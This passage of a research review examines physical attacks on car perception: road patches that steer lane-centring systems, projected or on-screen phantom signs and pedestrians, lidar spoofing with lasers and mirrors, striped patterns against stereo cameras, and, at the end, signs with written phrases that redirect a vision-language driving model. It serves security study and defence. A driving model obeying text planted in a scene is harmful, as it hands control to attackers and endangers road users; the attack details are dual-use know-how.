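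Jing and colleagues make a similar argument about their Tesla, writing that at 40 km/h it needs only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways. That figure looks wrong. The car travels 10.2 metres in that time, exactly twice the sideways distance, so the figure fits a car already pointing 30 degrees away from its lane and leaves out the time it takes to turn. Starting from straight ahead, the car would need a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car's tyres can provide. At a firm 3 metres per second squared the swerve takes 1.8 seconds, and at 1.5 it takes 2.6.

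The driver therefore has more time to react in the attack that moved a real Tesla than in the faster attack, which nobody has tested with a real patch on a real road.

### Whether supervising drivers react in time

Sato and colleagues assume a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, taken from California's handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. British guidance uses 3 seconds. Jing and colleagues cite a 2000 review by Green, which found reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events.

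By Green's figures, a driver on the local road would start to correct the car at about the moment it hit an oncoming car. At Jing and colleagues' crossroads, the same driver would start to correct after the Tesla had moved between 1 and 3 metres. That could prevent most of the swerve, but perhaps not a collision.

All of these figures are for people driving the car themselves, and most measure how soon they brake. Sato and colleagues argue that someone supervising lane centring is not actively steering, so grabbing the wheel should take about as long as braking normally does. That seems reasonable for a driver whose hands are off the wheel, but one who is holding it would feel it turn and might react sooner.

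Takeover time, which is how long a supervising driver needs to regain control from the automation, is the better measure. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator study by Loeb and colleagues in which Autopilot failed and the car crashed 6.2 seconds later unless the driver intervened. Forty per cent of the drivers did not react in time, so the 2.5-second figure is probably optimistic for many supervising drivers. The study doesn't show how many of the other 60% could have avoided the crash in one or two seconds.

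A driver who recognised the patch before the car reached it could have more time to react. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the car reached the lane line, about the same as for a plain road patch. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% would have taken over before the attack took effect. Most drivers would therefore first notice a problem when the car swerved. The car's lane-departure warning is unlikely to help, since it relies on the same lane network and did not sound in the Camry.

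In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested the driver as a safeguard in simulation. Their simulated car ran a recent version of OpenPilot at 50 mph, and they added a steering error to its output. With no safeguards, every attacked run ended with the car out of its lane or in a side collision. They then added a simulated driver who steered back after a fixed delay:

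| Driver's reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 78% |
| 1.5 s | 56% |
| 2.0 s | 58% |
| 2.5 s | 48% |
| 3.0 s | 53% |
| 3.5 s | 40% |

Quick reactions clearly help, but drivers who needed 2.5 seconds to react still prevented about half of the accidents. This is surprising because Sato and colleagues' cars reached the lane line in less than one second. One possible reason is that the simulated driver's reaction time was counted from when the car came within half a metre of a lane line. In four of the six traffic scenarios, OpenPilot came that close without any attack, so some of these drivers may already have been correcting the steering when the attack began. The added error may also have acted more slowly than Sato and colleagues' patches.

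Other safety systems did not always help the driver. When Chen and colleagues attacked the steering and the measured distance to the car in front at the same time, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding automatic emergency braking and OpenPilot's safety checks lowered this to 50–52%, because the braking system took priority over the driver, whose steering might have kept the car in its lane.

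Tesla's reply is therefore partly right. A driver can override the steering at any time, and an attentive one could probably limit a swerve like the one at the crossroads. But the driver would have to take over within about a second, and the evidence suggests that many supervising drivers could not.

### Newer driving models

Since Sato and colleagues' tests, OpenPilot has moved to a model that predicts the car's path directly from the camera images. Chen and colleagues took the size of the steering error from earlier work rather than testing a patch on this model, so their study does not establish whether a dirt pattern would still fool it.

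Other recent systems draw a small map of the road as they drive. A network takes images from cameras around the car and outputs the road edges, lane dividers and crossings as lines seen from above. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that these networks tend to make the two sides of the road match. At a fork, where one edge curves away, the network may draw that edge straight. Of the two models they tested, MapTR did this in 31 of 100 such scenes without any interference, and VectorMapNet in 60.

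An attacker can make this error more likely without touching the lane markings, by dazzling a camera from the roadside or putting up a printed pattern there. On recorded driving data, the attacks hid turns so that up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable. In other tests on recordings, the share of planned paths that would have hit a real road edge rose to 27%, though no car drove those paths. Lou and colleagues also produced wrong maps in physical tests with a vehicle at five real places.

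Even the map errors may depend on which road edge the attacker targets. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on a single point can fail because the network reconstructs the road from the edge the attacker left untouched. The paper's attack adds a second point when that helps.

Some research models plan a path directly from the camera image. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against several of them, only in simulation. In one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the planned path leave the road or enter the wrong lane. Across a larger set of drives, 22.8% of the plans from one model, DiffusionDrive, came dangerously close to a collision, up from 4.9%. A patch can evidently make such a model unsafe without causing the sideways swerve that lane attacks aim for. In another simulation study, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial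 Machine Learning* (2025), controllers and position rules sometimes overrode the bad steering caused by an attack.

None of these newer studies drove a full-size production car over a false marking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware, citing Sato and colleagues' patches and the stop-sign attacks that failed in complete systems.

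Newer models also make steering errors without being attacked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, studied shadows, reflections, tyre marks and road damage that resemble lane lines. LMDrive, a research system built on a language model, drifted out of position in 77.5% of simulator tests with such features and 11.25% of tests without them. OpenPilot followed simulated tyre marks into a wall.

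The physical tests used small robot cars on a model road. One robot, with an ordinary lane detector, completed 32 of 40 runs on a clean road and 9 of 40 with shadows or imitation road damage. The other, with a language-model system, completed 23 of 40 on the clean road and 4 of 40 with the shadows or damage. The robots often failed even on the clean road, so the results are weak evidence of how often a production car would fail. But they suggest that a driver who grabbed the wheel after a sudden swerve would have trouble telling a deliberate marking from a shadow.

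## Projected and displayed phantom objects

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, use the word "phantom" for a flat picture of a person, car or sign that someone projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. Phantoms differ from stickers and dirt-like road patches, which work because a network has learned to respond to patterns that mean nothing to a person. A picture of a stop sign has the right shape, colour and lettering, so a detector that labels it "stop sign" has recognised it correctly. The car makes a mistake only if it treats the picture as a real sign on its road.

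### Why software accepts a picture

A detector's training images show real people and signs, and rarely include projections labelled as fake. The detector therefore learns to match outlines, colours and textures, but not to check whether an object is solid or belongs where it is. When the Ben-Gurion team ran Faster R-CNN on photographs of advertisements, the detector marked the people in them as pedestrians.

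Automated driving systems can mistake ordinary objects for traffic signs and signals even without an attack. *bAdvertisement* (2022) mentions a Tesla that took a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and a Tesla system that took the moon for a yellow traffic light. The paper's own analysis found that leading detectors ignore a sign's colour and surroundings.

A single image also gives little information about distance. An object's height in the image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a 1.7-metre person 20 metres away looks as tall as an 85-centimetre picture 10 metres away. The car's movement can distinguish them, because the nearer object grows faster in the image as the car approaches. At 8 metres per second, the picture grows by about 9% in a tenth of a second and the person by about 4%. Two cameras side by side can also measure the distance,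 because a near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one.

Software that estimates depth from one camera does not reliably detect phantom objects. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested depth networks on 617 images from 72 real scenes that contained illusions. Printed pictures and replayed videos easily fooled the single-camera networks. Networks that compared two camera views had trouble mainly with glass and mirrors.

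For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional. All six single-camera networks tested predicted three-dimensional shapes on flat surfaces. The illusions scored about 861 on a measure of false curvature, compared with 54 for a version edited to remove the illusion. In one street scene, a network predicted a flat road from the whole image but an obstacle from a crop showing only that part of the road. These were general-purpose networks, so the results don't show how often a car's own software would fail.

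Measuring depth is more useful against a phantom pedestrian than a phantom sign, because real signs are also flat. To reject a sign shown on a screen, the software has to detect that the sign is out of place.

An attacker can use a phantom without knowing how the detector works. The Ben-Gurion team projected ordinary road signs onto various surfaces, and seven public sign detectors detected between 81% and 99.7% of them. Training a network to resist adversarial patterns probably wouldn't help much, since a better detector should recognise a good picture more often. The main disadvantage for the attacker is that people can also recognise the picture.

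### A speed limit projected from a drone

The group's first target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that could inform the driver but not control the car. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) reports that the device, fitted in a Renault Captur, detected a false 90 km/h sign projected from a drone as real on a town road with a limit of 30 km/h.

In more controlled tests, described in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues put the projector about 2.5 metres from a white screen and drove the car in a straight line at about 25 km/h. The Mobileye 630 never detected signs less than 16 centimetres across. It detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away, depending on their size. It could detect a sign that appeared for only a tenth of a second.

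The device accepted speed-limit signs in every colour the team tried, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle and a star. The researchers also projected 21 unusual speed limits. The device ignored 15 but displayed a limit for the other six, including 60 for a projected 69, 80 for 88, and 110 for both 180 and 190. Nassi and colleagues conclude that incorrect numbers can mislead the system. The results suggest that the software selected the closest match among the limits it could recognise, which can turn an absurd number into a believable one.

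### How a Tesla reacted

*Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) extended the group's tests to a car that acts on what it detects, a Tesla Model X with Autopilot. The first tests used Tesla's HW2.5 computer, and the roadside-screen test used its successor, HW3.

| Phantom | Test | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected on the road | Closed road, cruise control at 18 mph | Slowed to 14 mph |
| Lane lines projected on the road | Lines veering towards the other side | Steered into the oncoming lane |
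| Stop sign in a video advertisement | Campus road, 42-inch television | Stopped in the road |

These video demonstrations show what the car could do, but not how often it would do it. Press coverage also made the pedestrian test sound more dramatic than it was. The WIRED article *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* says the car stopped for a projected person, but the researchers recorded that its speed fell by only 4 mph.

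In the screen test described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) imitated a hacked digital billboard. They inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement, in the upper left corner of the picture, and played it on a television in the middle of the road. The car, driving on Autopilot, stopped when the sign appeared. A 42-inch widescreen television is only about 52 centimetres high, so the false sign was smaller than a standard stop sign, but the car evidently did not reject it because of its size. A real billboard, which nobody tested, would usually be larger, higher and further to the side.

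The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these could not have detected the projected pedestrian because it was not a solid object. Nassi and colleagues point out that the car acted on the camera data despite the conflict with the other sensors. Nassi told WIRED that Tesla had taken a "better safe than sorry" approach.

To find out how long a phantom must last to be detected, the team projected stop signs onto a screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla for between one and 24 video frames, or about 41 milliseconds to one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. In the group's later tests, the Mobileye device needed only about 125 milliseconds.

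These times are plausible for software that waits for several detections in a row, as Apollo's tracker does. Sign memory does not protect against such brief appearances. But the screen was very close, and a distant or dim phantom might need to appear for longer.

### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

The researchers contacted both companies in 2019. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, they said Mobileye saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its software had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. Cyber@BGU reports that Mobileye's executives thought this level of recognition would also be good enough for a partly self-driving car, where other inputs such as GPS would limit the effect of false signs.

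Mobileye is right that its recognition software worked as intended. But a driver would not obey a speed limit sign that a drone was projecting onto a wall, and the device could not distinguish that sign from a real one.

Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to turn on an experimental stop-sign function. The researchers replied, according to Threatpost, that this had not affected the car's braking for a pedestrian or its steering into the oncoming lane, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of the paper. Tesla responded to the 2020 results, as it had to the lane attacks, by saying that drivers must pay attention. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told WIRED that people do not use the system that way.

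Charlie Miller, who then led vehicle security at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would not have been susceptible, because it measures distance and velocity, which an image on a billboard does not change. This objection is convincing for a pedestrian projected on the road, where lidar would detect only a flat surface, but less so for a stop sign on a roadside screen, since lidar cannot read signs. The Ben-Gurion team did not test a car with lidar.

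### Light, surfaces and bystanders

A projected image becomes harder to see as the other light on the surface increases. A small projector that spreads 100 lumens over a square metre adds 100 lux. Street lighting provides roughly 10 lux, an overcast day around 10,000 and direct sun about 100,000. The image is therefore clear at night but adds only about 1% to the light on a wall under an overcast sky.

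In the Mobileye tests, the team made 20 drives in each hour of the day. The device accepted some projected signs at all hours, but more in the evening and at night. Cyber@BGU describes success as reasonably likely in light up to the brightness of a cloudy noon. A white screen close to the projector is about the best surface for an attacker, so I would not expect the same daytime results on an ordinary building. Nassi and colleagues also note that the device's pedestrian warning works only in daylight, when a projected pedestrian is faintest.

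Surfaces such as bricks and leaves distort a projected sign, and a car's headlights can wash out its details. Projecting onto a road is harder than onto a wall because asphalt reflects little light and the camera views it at a shallow angle. Nassi told Threatpost that the team had to brighten the projected man and distort his shape so that he looked upright from the car. The figure looks stretched from other viewpoints.

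The team used the drone in fewer tests than press accounts suggest. Local rules banned drones near roads, so it did not use one to project the pedestrian in the Tesla test.

A screen works in daylight and needs no projector. To make the false sign less noticeable, the researchers wrote an algorithm that finds parts of a video frame unlikely to attract attention. A person might easily miss a small sign that appears for half a second in the corner of an advertisement. The driver and anyone nearby are much more likely to notice a phantom pedestrian that stays on the road for several seconds. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must therefore keep exposures very brief, which gives the software fewer frames in which to detect the phantom.

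### A filter for false signs

The group proposed a filter called GhostBusters, which checks each detected sign using only the camera. It has four small neural networks, and each receives different information about the sign:

- **Context:** the surroundings with the sign blanked out, to judge whether a sign belongs there.
- **Surface:** the sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through.
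- **Light:** the brightness of each pixel, since a projected sign reflects light differently from a painted one.
- **Depth:** how the sign and its surroundings shift between frames as the car moves.

A final layer combines the four results and labels the sign real or fake. The researchers trained the networks on dashcam images of real signs at night and of phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. The first version, described in the January 2020 edition of *Phantom of the ADAS*, used only context, surface and reflected light.

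GhostBusters, a filter that combines four networks, caught 99.4% of phantoms in the test images without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. With the filter, fewer than 1% of phantoms fooled the seven public detectors on average. Checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor, so speed should not be a serious obstacle. The filter was also harder to fool with adversarial patterns than any of its four networks alone.

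The test produced zero false alarms, but it used only 5,108 images. Even if every image had shown a real sign and been an independent test, this result would be compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700. A car could pass 1,700 signs within weeks, and a filter that rejects a real stop sign creates the same danger as a hiding attack.

The results also come from night-time projections much like those in the training set. A printed advertisement lacks the unusual brightness of a projection. The team acknowledges that the depth check cannot tell a projected sign from a real one, so detection would often have to rely mostly on context.

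The alternative is to require agreement from another sensor. Nassi told WIRED that a car would probably have some accidents if it ignored every object its other sensors had not confirmed, because those sensors also miss real hazards. Miller replied that vehicles with lidar had largely solved this problem, but he gave no test results.

Nassi and colleagues had earlier suggested adding a code to each sign, containing its type, its location and a digital signature that an attacker could not forge. This would require cars to know their own position accurately and road authorities to add codes to all their signs. The researchers also suggested checking signs against a shared database, which needs an internet connection and regular updates.

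### Later phantoms in print, road art and infrared

Printed images need no projector or screen. For *bAdvertisement*, researchers altered a lottery advertisement so that part of it resembled a speed-limit sign, then stuck the print to the back of a car. Errors caused by an image in that position are plausible, since Kia already warns owners that its cameras can misread signs on other vehicles. A driver behind would see the advertisement for much longer than a half-second flash, but would have little reason to suspect it.

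Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, painted a car onto a simulated road. Their picture uses anamorphic art, which looks stretched from most directions but three-dimensional from one chosen viewpoint. If the camera is at height H and the false object should appear h tall at distance d, the drawing has to extend along the road for

L = d × h / (H − h)

For a camera 1.4 metres above flat ground, a drawing on the ground must be 7 metres long to depict an object 0.7 metres tall at a distance of 7 metres. An object 1.2 metres tall at the same distance needs a drawing 42 metres long. No drawing is long enough to depict an object as tall as the camera, so a picture on flat ground cannot show a full-height car to a camera below the car's roofline.

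The simulated car approached at 20 to 50 mph. The illusion began to fool the detector within about 10 metres, and at 7 metres it worked in every frame at all the speeds tested. From 3 to 9 metres, average success was 71% in sunny or cloudy weather, 63% at night and 56% in rain. Shuvo and Hossain designed the drawing with YOLO v2 and tested it on four other detectors, where average success ranged from 27% to 71%. Unlike a projection, the drawing works in daylight, but so far this has been shown only in simulation. A real painted road would have worn, dirty and uneven patches.

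The short range at which the car reacts to the picture limits how much it can slow down. A car that reacts 8 metres away and brakes from 30 mph at 6 metres per second squared would still be doing about 20 mph when it reached the picture. Shuvo and Hossain argue that the short range leaves the car too little time for a safe manoeuvre, but failing to stop before the picture doesn't matter because there is nothing to hit.

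The paper also simulates cars that send each other radio warnings. Each misled car broadcasts a false emergency warning, and the extra messages delay real ones. With 60 vehicles, the worst-case age of safety information rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds. The simulation assumes that the car has already misdetected the illusion as real and braked.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports a 2026 physical test on a small robot car with a single camera. The robot followed a track for five seconds, then researchers projected false lane lines onto the track for eight. Over ten runs, the steering command differed from normal by an average of 0.274 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.018 without an attack. The robot moved at 1 to 2 metres per second under controlled lighting, and the researchers did not measure how far it strayed from its path. The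 test shows that projected lines can still steer a simple camera-based system, but it is little evidence of how a full-size car with other sensors would respond.

The Mobileye researchers had also suggested projecting in infrared. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared persistence-of-vision display, in which rapidly changing lights merge into an image. The display makes software misclassify a traffic sign. Unlike a sticker, it can be switched on when a car approaches, and the attacker can change its pattern. An infrared filter should weaken this attack, as it does the laser attack.

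### What happens behind the braking car

Projected lane lines can move a car into oncoming traffic, as in the Tesla demonstration, but the most common reaction in these tests was false braking, which mainly endangers the vehicle behind.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, the front one slows by Δv, and the driver behind brakes equally hard t seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

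Δv × t

If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the Tesla's drop from 18 to 14 mph would shorten the gap between the vehicles by about 2.7 metres. A complete stop would shorten it by 12 metres from 18 mph and by 34 metres from 50 mph. A driver who keeps a two-second gap and reacts within that time has enough room in all three cases, but a driver who keeps a one-second gap does not have enough for either complete stop. A lorry that cannot brake as hard as the car in front needs more space. Crash records give a better idea of how often false braking ends in a collision, because they include drivers who follow too closely.

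The Tesla tests took place at low speed on closed roads, so they provide no evidence that a phantom would stop a car on a motorway. They are also old, and no team seems to have published a test of projected or displayed phantoms on a car sold since 2023. Ma and colleagues' printed posters fooled the sign readers of two production cars, which suggests that some commercial software still accepts signs that look wrong to people. But those cars only displayed the false sign, so the result does not show whether a current model would brake for a projected pedestrian or a stop sign on a billboard.

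## Whether newer vehicle designs resist these attacks

Most demonstrations on production cars that act on what they detect used Teslas with hardware or software from 2016 to 2020, and the cars' mistakes all began with a camera. Newer vehicles may add lidar, compare the camera's output with a planned route, or use a model that can read and reason about text. Each change makes some older attacks harder, but researchers have already found ways to attack most of the new designs.

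### Sensors on current vehicles

Robotaxis have the most sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also uses thermal cameras, which detect heat. Tesla instead began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, so its cars now depend on cameras. Many other driver-assistance systems pair a front camera with radar.

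Sign reading has probably changed least, because lidar and radar cannot read a sign. The tests on four cars from 2023 and 2024 are therefore still the best guide to how current vehicles handle altered signs, whatever other sensors they have.

Detection of other vehicles has changed more. Many camera-based cars now have cameras on every side, and newer software combines the images on a single grid around the car, called a bird's-eye view, before detecting objects. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested attacks meant to hide a vehicle from this kind of software in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. In simulation, an older kind of patch on part of a vehicle hardly affected detection. The team then designed a pattern for the whole vehicle, printed it and stuck it on a full-size Audi. Models not used to design the pattern missed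 the camouflaged car in 51% of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint.

That is a high rate for a black-box transfer attack, but the unfamiliar detectors were all versions of BEVFormer, the model Lyu and colleagues designed the pattern for. They also tested the pattern on photographs from their own camera rig rather than on a car that had to brake. Having to cover several cameras' views evidently forces an attacker to alter much more than a small patch, but it doesn't prevent the attack.

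### Rules that overrule a fooled model

A driving system does not have to follow its neural network's recommendations. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested attacks on complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. The researchers used three camera-based programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, and left their code unchanged. They designed printed patches with full knowledge of each program's neural network but assumed the attacker could not see the rest of the program.

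Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three programs. The team repeated the test three times with TCP, and the car stopped every time. A patch of random noise did not stop it, nor did a patch designed without accounting for how the simulator changes colours and light. All these tests used one stretch of straight road, so they show that the attack can work on different programs, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

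Steering was much harder to manipulate. The team tried to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and to make it miss a right turn at another location. The patches changed the network's proposed path, but neither TCP nor NEAT steered the car out of its lane. Both programs use GPS to compare the proposed path with the direction of the next point on the planned route. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the route point instead.

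The researchers confirmed the cause by switching the rules off. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still made its turn. NEAT went wrong when the researchers also replaced the network's output with a constant false direction. Its controller, which converts the proposed path into steering commands, evidently passed on a large, lasting error but not the weaker one from the patch.

For TCP, the GPS rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Attacks might also fail in the remaining locations, because the controller could still correct the error. The study gives no separate steering result for Rails, which has no GPS input and outputs steering commands directly.

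The same programs can resist false steering but not false stopping because of what a planned route contains. It shows where the car should go, so software can recognise a turn in the wrong direction, but it doesn't show whether a pedestrian has just stepped into the road. A rule that overrode unexpected braking would be dangerous, because most emergencies are unexpected.

The protection against steering attacks may also be weaker on a real road. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so a real car would need a detailed map and a better estimate of its position. The rule must also allow manoeuvres such as passing a parked van. It could probably catch a swerve like the Tesla's 5.1 metres into the oncoming lane, but it is much less likely to catch a drift of 0.57 metres, which Sato and colleagues calculated would be enough for a collision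 on a narrow road.

The stopping results are also not direct evidence about cars on sale. The researchers know of no deployed vehicle that uses these programs, and they turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the colours easier to control than those of a real print.

### How lidar exposes a flat image

Lidar measures how long a laser pulse takes to return. If the pulse returns after time t, the surface is at distance

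d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A return after 133 billionths of a second means a surface 20 metres away. Thousands of such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. A pedestrian projected onto the road adds no upright shape to that outline, so the lidar and the camera disagree.

The car then needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. If it brakes when either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker who can fool only the camera can't hide a real obstacle, because the lidar still detects it, but can make the car brake for one that isn't there. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, that attacker can no longer make it brake for a false one, but hiding a real one becomes easier because fooling either sensor is enough.

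The same trade-off applies when an attacker targets both sensors. If each attack works 10% of the time and the two are independent, then under these simple rules adding a second sensor lowers the success rate to 1% for an attack that must fool both sensors and raises it to 19% for an attack that needs to fool only one.

Real systems can do better than either rule, for example by weighting the camera more in good light and lidar more at night. They still have to choose between unnecessary braking and missed obstacles when the evidence conflicts.

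Lidar also helps less with detecting lanes than with detecting obstacles. Paint has almost no height, so lidar has to detect a line by how strongly it reflects the laser, and a false marking could reflect strongly too.

### Lasers and mirrors

A lidar has to distinguish echoes of its own light pulses from other pulses. An attacker with a laser can add false points by sending pulses that the sensor registers as echoes, or overwhelm the sensor so that it loses the real points. These attacks interfere with the sensor itself, whereas a sticker changes only the scene. They require special equipment and a clear line of sight.

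A team led by Takami Sato built a system that tracks a moving car and automatically aims at its small lidar sensor, a task that had looked like a major obstacle to attackers. In a paper presented in 2025, the team reported hiding objects from the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96% and the equipment up to 110 metres away. The attack could also work on newer lidars that mark their pulses to recognise their own echoes, if the attacker knew the timing of the scan. Speed alone is therefore not a dependable defence, although the equipment is far harder to obtain than tape.

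Mirrors need no electronics. When a lidar pulse hits a mirror, it bounces off towards some other surface and returns by the same route. The lidar assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror at a distance of

d = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the other surface

If a mirror is 5 metres from the lidar and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the false point appears 9 metres away in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse onto empty road or somewhere that returns no echo, the lidar can miss a real object behind the mirror.

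Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tried both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving*, using a Kia Soul with a roof-mounted lidar and Autoware, an open-source driving software package. In the hiding test, a mirror stood between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle tested, and Autoware marked its position as free space. Autoware did not mark the mirror as an obstacle either.

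In the appearing test, a small mirror produced a group of points that Autoware labelled "unknown". With larger mirrors, Autoware detected a vehicle that wasn't there, with a confidence of 65% and then 74%. When Autoware drove the car towards the largest mirror at 8 km/h, it stopped for the false vehicle. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped well before the turn, partway through it, or abruptly at very close range.

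Yahia and colleagues follow the effect of a change in the scene through to a car's own brakes, which most studies of new designs don't do. But they give no success rate for the autonomous runs. Autoware's detector also used only lidar, so the result doesn't show what a vehicle that combines lidar with cameras would do.

The collisions in the study occurred only in simulation. The team added false points to a car's lidar data as it approached a junction at about 25 km/h. The car stopped within about a second, and the car behind hit it in all three mirror arrangements. A basic car-following program controlled the rear car, so this is weak evidence of how often a human driver would fail to stop.

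Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing the lidar data with a camera's, because they expect the phantom to appear only in the lidar data. They did not test this, and the assumption is doubtful. An ordinary mirror also reflects visible light, so a camera near the lidar might record a reflected car in much the same place. Camera and lidar data also differ when there is no attack, for example in darkness.

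When the researchers tried a thermal camera, it showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against the warmer road and nothing unusual where the lidar had falsely detected a vehicle. This is promising for vehicles with thermal cameras, such as Zoox's, although the contrast would be weaker when the road and the mirror were at similar temperatures.

### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Subaru's EyeSight driver assistance has long measured distance with two cameras side by side, a design called stereo vision. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from the shift between them:

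Z = f × B / shift

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. Stereo vision should make flat pictures of pedestrians less convincing, since it can measure that every part of the picture lies on one surface.

Stereo depth estimation is vulnerable when it matches a point in one camera's image to the same point in the other's. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, shifts that differ from the correct one by a multiple of s match almost as well. Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 35 centimetres apart, and a striped surface is 20 metres away. The correct shift is 17.5 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 22.5 pixels also fits and would put the surface at 15.6 metres, while a shift of 12.5 would put it at 28 metres.

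Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities exploited this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

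The university's announcement gives no success rate and names no vehicle model. *DepthVanish* also gives reason to doubt that every striped surface would fool the software. When its researchers only repeated a pattern within a patch, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres and the true distance was 7 metres. The software can often use the edges of a patch and its surroundings to choose the right match. The researchers had to adjust the intervals in the pattern to look for an effective attack.

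Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team modified conventional stereo software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and altered the AI models for the same purpose. Because the defence deals with the cause of the error, it should help with fences as well as attacks.

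Stereo vision is also vulnerable to hiding attacks. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed texture that covers an object and makes the object's measured depth blend into the background. The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo images. It led to missed obstacles and bad path planning when they tested it on a complete set of perception software.

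### How much testing has involved real vehicles

There is little evidence on vehicles with several sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025, and only seven tested attacks on systems that combine sensors. Some of these attacks changed the data from only one sensor and still misled the combined system, while others targeted several sensors together. Objects that fool camera and lidar at once are especially important because they remove the disagreement between the sensors that a car could use to detect the attack.

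Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world testing, and fewer covered varied weather and light. A real-world test can be as limited as filming an altered object with a phone, so even fewer studies must have used a complete vehicle. Sixteen studies proposed defences designed for several sensors. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend sensor fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated.

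Testing a complete vehicle is difficult in practice because it requires a closed track, a safety driver and an expensive car. Manufacturers do not usually let outsiders examine how their software combines its sensors, and few research groups have all the skills needed to attack two sensors at once.

To try to fill part of the gap, Khan and colleagues proposed an attack that would use infrared light to fool the camera and a laser or electromagnetic interference to fool the lidar. They simulated it, without building the equipment, by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street image and adding a matching group of points to the lidar data. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

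This result is less informative than it sounds because the researchers assumed the attacker had already done the hardest part, getting matching false data into both sensors. They estimate that the two signals would have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, and the infrared light would have to get past the camera's filter. It is also unclear whether the test involved fusion. The researchers describe the detector, PointPillars, as a fusion model in their account of the test but as a lidar detector elsewhere in the review. If it used only lidar data, the pasted picture did not affect the result.

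### Signs that give orders to a language model

Some newer systems include a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A driving system can use it to describe what is ahead and suggest what the car should do. Such models are attractive because they may handle unusual scenes that nobody wrote a rule for. But because they can read text in images, they may also treat words in the scene as instructions.

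In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied this using signs written in plain language. Their method builds a list of short phrases, tries them on images of a scene, and searches for the wording and colours that most often change the model's decision. They looked for a single sign that works in many images, since an attacker can't know exactly which image the car will record.

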